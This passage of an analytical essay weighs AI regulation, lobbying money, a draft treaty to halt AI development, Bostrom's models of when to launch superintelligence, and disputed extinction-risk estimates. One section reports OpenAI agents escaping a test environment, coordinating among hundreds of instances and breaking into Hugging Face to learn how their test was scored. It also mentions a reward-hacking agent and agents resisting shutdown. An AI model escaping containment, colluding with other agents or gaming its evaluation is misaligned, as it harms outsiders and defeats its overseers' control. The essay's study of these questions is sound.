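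By then the industry was also spending heavily to oppose state AI laws. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025 but removed it from that year's budget law, according to Morgan Lewis. That August, a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.) Leading the Future said it wanted one national policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections.

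Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, started a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. They hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and argued that most of the political money was going to opponents of regulation. Both sides therefore had industry money, but supporters of safeguards had announced less of it.

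### Why a promoter's motive does not settle the matter

A reason counts in favour of a law, while a motive explains why somebody supports it. Preventing biological attacks is a reason for SB 53, and a donor's hope of protecting trillions of future people is a motive for supporting it. A person's motive can also be one of the reasons for a law, as when a legislator supports a safety law because she wants people to be safe, but the two often differ.

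On one view, public justification depends only on the reasons for a law. A citizen who must obey a law wants to know whether she has grounds to accept it, and she can work that out from the text and the facts. She can't know the motives of 120 legislators, which differed from one to another. If a bad motive alone made a law illegitimate, the same statute could be legitimate in Illinois and illegitimate in California, depending on who had lobbied for it. Citizens would also lose good laws, since almost every statute passes with help from someone who expects to gain by it.

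The US Supreme Court took a similar view of a real Sabbath law in *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961). It accepted that Sunday closing laws had begun as religious measures but upheld Maryland's because, by then, the law served to give everyone a common day of rest.

The Court did look behind a stated purpose in *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987). Louisiana had required public schools that taught evolution to teach "creation science" as well, and claimed that the aim was academic freedom. But the law gave teachers no new freedom, and the Court concluded that the stated purpose was a sham and the real one was to promote a religious belief. The Court has since abandoned the general test behind that ruling, but the method is still useful here. When a law fits its official reason badly and some other reason well, that is evidence that the official reason isn't the real one.

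An AI law might fit its stated purpose badly if it promised public safety but penalised companies for delaying technological maturity. A law captured by large companies would probably put most of its costs on their small rivals. The actual laws instead reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Exempting smaller companies fits the safety purpose imperfectly, since they could also build a dangerous model, but SB 53's findings explain that the exemption is meant to avoid burdening them and acknowledge that the state may later need to cover them.

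### What hidden motives and concentrated money can damage

Rawls's standard also requires officials to be sincere. A senator might privately care most about the far future but argue for a bill by talking about seatbelts. If she would still vote for it after deciding that future people don't matter, she is not deceiving anyone, because she believes the reasons she gives are sufficient. If she would drop the bill, she is telling her constituents that it is worth the burden on them when she thinks it isn't.

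That kind of insincerity does harm even when the public reasons are sound, because voters rely on the speaker for facts. They cannot easily check how likely a model is to help a terrorist. Someone who thinks trillions of lives are at stake has an incentive to overstate that likelihood, and an investor with a billion dollars in AI companies has an incentive to understate it. In both cases, the public argument may contain no contested doctrine but still include a number biased by the speaker's interests.

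Money can also determine which problems a legislature considers. Suppose ten harms from AI each justify a law, but a committee has time for only three. If one group of donors pays for the fellows who brief the committee and the experts who testify to it, the three harms that concern those donors most may come first. Even if each resulting law passed the removal test, people worried about the other seven harms would have been treated unfairly. This seems to me the strongest surviving version of the complaint about Open Philanthropy. To establish it, critics would need evidence that the fellows changed what Congress worked on, in addition to a list of who paid their salaries.

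Rawls thought that citizens with similar talent and motivation should have roughly equal chances of affecting policy, whatever their wealth. A $20 million gift and a $100 million fund both violate that principle, whether the donor is a longtermist, an accelerationist or simply a shareholder. The spending can also keep the real reasons out of the debate. Early in 2026 an affiliate of Leading the Future ran an advertisement attacking Bores over his past work for Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration authorities. The group had targeted him because of the RAISE Act, but voters learned nothing about the act from the advertisement.

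Disclosure would be most useful for judging experts' sincerity and evidence. If every fellow's funding were public, a senator could see that four seemingly separate experts shared one donor and treat their agreement with more caution. Witnesses could state their financial interests, and their membership of organised movements that fund the work, before giving a probability. Super PACs already have to name their donors, but nonprofit advocacy groups, which both sides of the AI fight use, generally do not.

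Disclosing donors would not make influence more equal. Voters in Bores's district could look up who funds Leading the Future and still see its advertisements twenty times a day. A donor register also would not put a neglected harm on a committee's agenda. People might even reason less well if they learned to check a witness's funding and then stop listening.

Demands for disclosure can also be used against critics. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small nonprofit that had sponsored SB 53, and Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Calvin said the subpoena also covered his private messages about the bill and that Musk had nothing to do with Encode's work. A rule requiring groups to name large donors would have let OpenAI learn what it had a legitimate interest in knowing, without exposing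 anyone's correspondence with legislators.

Fixing the agenda problem instead requires legislatures to pay for their own expertise. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on scientific questions until it cut off the office's funding in 1995. Members with their own technical staff would have less need of fellows whose salaries come from a philanthropist or Microsoft.

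## Proposals for a long halt and the weight of future lives

The American state laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report accidents, so even a modest danger to people now alive can justify them. A decades-long halt to AI development would have far greater drawbacks. If advanced AI would cure fatal diseases, people would die waiting for it, and whether the wait was worthwhile might depend on how much future generations count.

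### A draft treaty

One detailed proposal comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary, written to show what the prohibition called for in the 2025 Statement could look like.

They define superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows in advance which system would be the first to qualify, so the working rules set limits well short of it:

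- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations.
- Developers need approval and monitoring for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Governments must stop research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.

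The state laws apply only above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would bar companies from training new models on that scale. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The research ban is the most unusual part, and Scher and colleagues say they regret having to propose it. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for a decade, developers could match a model's ability using about 1/59,000 of the original computation, and inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

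The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last for decades. Governments could lift it after researchers had solved alignment problems for years and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would run the system by consensus, so either country could block any relaxation of the halt.

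To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies would locate existing chips, and inspectors would check how their owners used them. Officials would interview AI researchers and track where they worked. Countries would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Violators would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their hardware. Countries that never joined would face the same threat. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and give up its large chip clusters.

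A treaty that limits what scientists may study affects basic liberties, so it needs public reasons even on Rawls's narrower boundary. Scher and colleagues offer such reasons. The preamble to their proposed treaty refers to "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor", and neither it nor the accompanying argument mentions future generations or posthumans. They think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. They also expect a halt to help with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, so people who doubt that AI will escape control might still support one. They admit that a halt would mean forgoing useful technology, burdening industry and giving governments powers they could abuse.

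Yudkowsky considers disaster almost certain, but Scher and colleagues base their argument on a lower estimate. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes extinction at around 10%. They call this risk unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

The comparison with a reactor is incomplete because the reactor's neighbours can get electricity some other way, while a superintelligence might save the lives of the people it endangers. The reasons for the treaty contain no contested doctrine, but they must also be strong enough to justify a halt of decades. Whether they are depends on what people would lose by waiting.

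### Ten million years for one percentage point

For a total utilitarian who counts every possible future person, the loss from waiting is tiny as a share of the whole future but enormous in absolute terms. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even if only ordinary biological people ever lived there, with 10 billion around each star.

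Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay removes only a small fraction of the future, whereas extinction removes all of it. If the good future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, about as much as adding one percentage point to the risk of losing everything. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

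At that rate, a 50-year halt would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by five millionths of a percentage point. A citizen who gives no weight to possible future people has no reason to accept that trade.

The same utilitarian has a strong reason to fear a halt that never ends, which Bostrom's definition counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a halt would cut it to 5% but had a 6% chance of becoming permanent. The halt would lower the chance of reaching the vast future from 90% to about 89%, so she should oppose it. A permanent halt is a real possibility under MIRI's treaty, which lasts until both superpowers agree to relax it. Strong longtermism therefore favours a very long halt only if people can be confident of ending it.

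Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view in 2003, on which our duties are mainly to people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to those people, not because it prevents new lives. He thought someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before technology could help. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, also says that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed".

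### Bostrom's sum for the living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantified that balance. He counted only existing people and set aside "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejected the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

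Bostrom's next model is more realistic because waiting makes the launch safer. It assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion every year, while people die at a constant rate. The table shows some of the delays that give existing people the most expected years of life, as given in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
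|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% of its current level | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is most useful when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

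These results depend heavily on valuing a year of life centuries from now as much as next year. When Bostrom discounts later years by 3% a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 years in present terms, and the ordinary 40 years about 18. By my calculation, the 97% limit then falls to about 44%. With a 50% risk that research reduces by 1% a year, discounting raises his recommended delay from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the recommendation returns to an immediate launch.

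Another of Bostrom's assumptions strongly favours speed. To give people 40 more years on average, his model has one person in 40, or 2.5%, die every year. But he also reports 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million a year, which is only 0.75% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so his model greatly overstates how many would die during a short delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer is a little lower, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still around a decade.

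Bostrom's final models add a pause after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to move fastest then, because researchers could study the actual system. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then perhaps wait for months or a few years.

Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a system. Once it exists, they argue, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. This disagreement is about engineering and security, so counting future people would not settle it. Researchers would learn more from Bostrom's pause if they could safely contain the finished system, but a pause at that point might come too late if the system could escape or be stolen.

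### What a year of waiting costs

A simpler calculation makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Suppose a government can launch superintelligence today or a year from today, and a safe launch would prevent all deaths. Waiting a year costs 0.75% of living people their lives, while extinction would kill 100% of them. If only present people count, the delay breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. (If the risk starts at 10%, the exact figure is 0.68 points, because some of those who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

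At this rate, about 14% of people alive today would die during a 20-year halt, and more would die as they aged. If the risk of extinction is 10%, that halt would lose more of their lives than it saved, even if it removed the risk completely. Deaths during the halt would equal the lives saved after at most about 14 years.

For people who care only about the living and expect superintelligence to end death, a 10% risk does not justify the decades of delay that Scher and colleagues have in mind. But few people hold exactly those views, and the answer is sensitive to each assumption.

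| Assumptions | Cut in extinction risk needed for a 1-year delay | For a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only present people count, and safe AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points | 14 points |
| The same, but safe AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.075 points | 1.5 points |
| Safe AI would prevent every death, but a death in an extinction counts as three ordinary deaths | 0.25 points | 4.7 points |
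| Safe AI would prevent every death, and each future person counts 1% as much as a living one | 0.056 points | 1 point |
| Bostrom's total utilitarian of 2003 | 0.0000001 points | 0.000002 points |

The second row changes a factual assumption. A cure discovered by AI still has to be tested on patients, manufactured and delivered, including to villages without clinics. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of full AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then time to spread. The result also depends on how long the survivors would live. If AI gave each person it saved only 10 more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even cut for a year's delay would be about 0.19 points.

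The weight of three in the third row is an invented figure to represent a common attitude. In Bostrom's calculation, a 1% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 1% of people. Most of us would see a difference, because if 82 million people die, the other eight billion can bury them and bring up their children. Bostrom allows for risk aversion, but only about the length of a person's own life, and the effect is small. In one of his cases, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, it changes the best delay from zero to 1.1 years.

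The fourth row uses the earlier example of unmodified people living on Earth for 100,000 years. If each of them counts for 1% as much as a person alive today, together they count for 12.5 times as much as everyone now alive. Extinction would prevent their lives, but a delay would not. Someone who gives them this modest weight could accept a 20-year halt that cut the risk from 10% to 9% without being a strong longtermist. A person who gives possible people no weight could still reject that part of the argument.

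### The contested value behind the case for speed

The removal test also applies to arguments against a halt. Bostrom's case for speed does not mention trillions of future people, but its large numbers come from the premise that living for 1,400 years would be 35 times as good as living for 40. A transhumanist would probably accept that premise, but people who think a good life has a natural length, or believers who expect a better life after death, might not.

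Bostrom discusses a similar view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little. He accepts that anyone who held this view would want significantly longer delays. He rejects the view because he thinks people dislike the prospect of extreme old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

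That study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk everyone's death for another thousand years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97% to 33%. The wish to cure cancer and dementia is clearly a public reason. The value of a 1,400-year life is much more open to dispute, and a government that hurried towards superintelligence to make such lives possible would also be acting on a contested doctrine.

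### Objections to the surgery comparison

A surgeon may not operate on a patient without his consent, even if the operation would raise his life expectancy. Similarly, a developer who launched a dangerous superintelligence would be imposing a risk on eight billion people without their consent. The people in charge might also be unusually willing to gamble. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk.

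Defenders of speed can reply that nobody asked the woman with a fatal illness whether she consents to a halt. They are right, and she has a strong complaint. But many moral traditions, and most legal systems, treat exposing someone to a deadly risk as worse than failing to provide a possible cure. A citizen can accept that distinction without any view about the far future. Under it, developers must obtain public authorization before they launch, but the public may decide how long to wait. Voters who wanted the cure badly enough could give their permission next year.

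Adding up years of life also leaves out how those years are distributed. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can represent the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity would still raise average life expectancy if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would call that a good outcome for existing people.

Bostrom argues that a government that gave extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This is a serious argument on behalf of the woman with the fatal illness, whom advocates of a halt seldom mention. But it depends on her receiving the treatment and caring mainly about her own survival.

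In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that the paper's calculation leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom had already considered concern for relatives in the paper and thought it might roughly cancel out, since old people want their grandchildren to live and young people want the same for their grandparents. That reply covers the survival of particular relatives, but not the wish that a family, a language or a religious community should continue after all its present members have died. Extinction would defeat that wish, although ordinary deaths do not.

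The critic also described the paper as "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems" and predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. A defender replied that the person-affecting view need not be correct to be worth studying, since it could be part of a more plausible view. Both points seem fair. Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), omits that warning.

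In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is right that Bostrom favours building the capability quickly, but Bostrom also recommends being ready to pause before deployment. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Even if he and Bostrom both cared only about people now alive, they could still disagree about rushing, because the answer depends heavily on how dangerous an early launch would be.

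### When the danger is very high

If the danger is great enough, a long halt can be justified without counting future generations or giving extinction any special weight. Suppose an immediate launch has a 95% chance of killing everyone, and 30 years of research would reduce that to 20%. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait at today's death rate, and perhaps a third once we allow for ageing. Even with the higher figure, a person alive today would have, on average, a just over 50% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 5% with an immediate launch.

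This is close to the situation Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares believe we are in, and for them the case for a halt lasting decades is straightforward. Scher and colleagues weaken that case when they argue that a 10% risk would be enough. They may hope to persuade readers who don't believe doom is nearly certain, but those readers need a further reason to wait for decades, such as doubts about what AI would cure, a special horror of extinction or some concern for future generations.

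The argument also requires the halt to work. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to secret military projects, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making a sudden restart more dangerous than steady progress. An enforcement system strong enough to prevent all this might become a tool of tyranny. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people could control a superintelligence. Evidence about inspections, smuggling and past arms treaties is relevant to this dispute, and neither side needs a theory about future people to assess that evidence.

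### How long, and who decides when it ends

The case for a halt of a year or two depends mostly on estimates of how much risk research would remove. Even on the assumptions least favourable to waiting, such a halt is worthwhile if each year of research removes more than about three-quarters of a percentage point of risk. People who disagree about the value of future lives can therefore both support a short halt, or both oppose it if they think research would achieve less.

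The case for a halt of several decades depends more on values, unless the danger is very high or AI would save few lives. To defend a 30-year halt, a government that accepted the 10% estimate and expected AI to end most disease would have to explain why avoiding extinction matters more than the deaths of perhaps a third of the people now alive. Citizens with many different outlooks could accept reasons based on consent or on the continuation of families and communities, but not an appeal to trillions of possible lives.

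A permanent ban raises a different question of value, since someone content with human life as it is might welcome one. The treaty has no end date, so whoever holds a veto when researchers claim to have solved the safety problem will decide this question.

Governments could make a halt expire after, say, five years unless the parties renewed it. Before each renewal, officials would have to show how much the risk had fallen and what harm the delay had done. Scher and colleagues would probably object that one failed vote could restart the AI race, which could be fatal if they are right about the danger. But people who are losing their chance of a cure because of the delay have a strong claim to see that evidence more than once in their lifetimes.

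## Disputed risk estimates and who must justify what

Regular reviews of a halt would help only if officials could say how great the danger was to begin with, but experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Critics of AI safety can therefore grant that nobody needs longtermism to fear extinction and still charge that a law based on a 10% chance of disaster imposes one side's guess on everyone.

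### What the surveys measure

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. On one question, the median answer was a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", up from 5% a year earlier.

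Other groups have given very different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament between specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what a Harvard audience thought before hearing a discussion of the subject.

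| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100 | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | Median 2.13% |
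| Audience at the Harvard event | Nearly the same as the AI researchers | Median about 50% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about existential risk, which probably explains much of its alarm. A milder form of this selection bias affects expert panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, partly by letting participants nominate colleagues. It defined experts as people with knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing AI's harms. That definition is sensible for ranking dangers, but people who doubt the dangers are less likely to work on them.

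AI Impacts avoided this by inviting researchers regardless of their views, but most did not answer. Across three versions of the extinction question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more. They number about 760, or 4% of those invited, and nobody knows whether the researchers who did not answer worry less. The survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

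Like Ord's estimate for AI, the 10% includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so it is not the chance of mass death. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that changes in framing can substantially alter survey results. AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the project asked instead about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. People with a settled model of AI progress would not give answers 56 years apart to such similar questions.

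Estimates from famous individuals are no firmer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun's estimate as under 0.01% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's as over 95%. It gives Geoffrey Hinton's as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50%. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, but the models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

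The disagreement matters more for some policies than for others. On the break-even figures worked out earlier from Shulman and Thornley's numbers, $10 billion of safety research pays for itself if it cuts the decade's risk by 0.0015 percentage points. If the total risk were 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit, the research would have to remove 15% of it, which is demanding but conceivable. A $300 billion regulation could not pay for itself even if it eliminated the risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. If he is right, the regulation would need to remove less than half of 1% of the risk to pay for itself.

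Researchers who agree on a risk estimate may still disagree about what to do. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. About a third chose faster, a third slower, and most of the rest the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have changed, or the questions' wording may explain the difference.

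### The argument behind the numbers

Since nobody can count past extinctions, an estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it. The philosopher David Thorstad examined one of the main lines of reasoning in June 2026. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, starts from a version by Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the years to 2070:

1. Developers will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost.
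2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The first five claims are forecasts. Only the sixth makes a value judgment, and Thorstad mentions philosophers who reject it because they see no loss when possible people never come to exist. A citizen who agrees with them can still accept the sixth claim if she expects to be among those killed. So the argument doesn't depend on longtermism, and a critic has to dispute its forecasts.

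Thorstad attacks the third and fourth. Both usually rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as resources and continued operation, because these help with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that agents will therefore do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to end in catastrophe, an agent must want power so much that it is willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad calls this stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks its defenders have not established it.

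Some people who warn about AI risk point to mistakes in training. In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad answers that such blunders are typical of simple systems with crude goals. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would use Russell's method, it refused on moral grounds.

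Others rely on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows, roughly, that most ways of reassigning an agent's values among the possible outcomes favour keeping options open over shutting down. Thorstad objects that counting these reassignments doesn't show which values training will produce. For example, a man who meets an old lady at a crossing can help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Three-quarters of the possible rankings of these options put a crime first, but that doesn't make a decently raised man likely to commit one.

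Thorstad has found a gap in the argument, but he hasn't shown that AI is safe. He also deals with only one route to disaster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes that route from accidents and misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. Thorstad's critique doesn't make a law against helping people make biological weapons any less reasonable. A model's answer to a question about tumours is also weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it has tools and a task to finish.

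### What the Hugging Face attack shows

That weakness became plain a month after Thorstad's paper. The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's scorer worked.

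This is good evidence that agents can harm outsiders while pursuing a goal that involves no malice. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes it as partly what "AI doomers" had long worried about. It is also a reason not to rely on what a model says about ethics, since agents built on a model that can explain why hacking is wrong may hack anyway. It supports rules on containment and incident reporting, whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction.

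The attack doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents were trying to get information about a test, and nothing METR found suggests that they would have sacrificed human lives for it. Killing eight billion people is also far harder than breaking into servers. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, who compares building a lethal virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes everything collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter system might trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Xing is describing the difficulty today, while Larsen is describing a future system, so the attack doesn't show who is right.

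How far such an attack should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more likely they think it is in a world heading for extinction than in one that is not. A citizen who put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% should raise her estimate to about 2% if she considers the attack twice as likely in a world heading for extinction, and to about 9% if she considers it ten times as likely. Experts can dispute that ratio as easily as they disputed the original 1%. Still, some who know the technology well have become more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

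### May a law rest on disputed science?

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls limited the factual claims, as well as the values, that public reason could use. He allowed common sense, and the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". He excluded elaborate economic theories that economists disputed, because citizens should be able to see that a law has adequate grounds.

The risk of extinction from AI looks controversial by this standard. Porter and Gibbons reach the same view using a related rule in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. They treat asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics as uncontroversial existential risks, but say it is still debatable whether misaligned AI belongs with them. The implications for legislation depend on how strictly we read Rawls, and older disputes about risk are a good test.

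On a strict reading, legislators must leave out any scientific claim that competent experts dispute. In its first report, in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was certain that human emissions were adding greenhouse gases to the air. But it estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, and it did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Under the strict reading, legislators in 1990 could have cited the greenhouse effect but no forecast of its severity, which would have left little case for an expensive carbon tax. Oil companies could also have kept the forecasts out of politics for as long as they could pay experts to dispute them, which is a serious defect in a rule meant to protect citizens. Applied to AI, the strict reading would bar both Hubinger's 10% estimate and LeCun's 0.01%, so nobody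 could cite expert reassurance either.

On a second reading, which concerns methods, legislators may use a disputed claim if others can check its evidence and reasoning by standards that citizens share. The climate forecasts of 1990 qualify, provided that officials state the uncertainty, because scientists had published their assumptions and temperature records could later confirm or contradict the results. Widespread belief would not be enough to justify using a prophecy that God will flood the coasts. For AI, legislators could on this reading use laboratory tests of whether a model helps with pathogens, METR's findings about the attack, and both Carlsmith's argument and Thorstad's objections. They would give little weight to a percentage based only on someone's intuition, although a survey can show what researchers believe.

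Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, would probably find even this too permissive. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they will resemble religious arguments. Nobody can safely test whether AI will kill everyone, but engineers can test many of the steps that might lead there, such as whether agents resist shutdown or break out of containment, and a public argument can rest on those.

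On the third reading, the standard of proof falls as the stakes rise. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked, defends the underlying principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be for us to safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Thiokol warned, with data but not proof, that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the seven people on board died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked afterwards thought the risk was about 1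 in 100.

The strict reading would have required ignoring the engineers' warning because the managers disputed it, which is a good reason to reject that reading. Governments also took a precautionary approach to climate change. The 1992 United Nations climate convention says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

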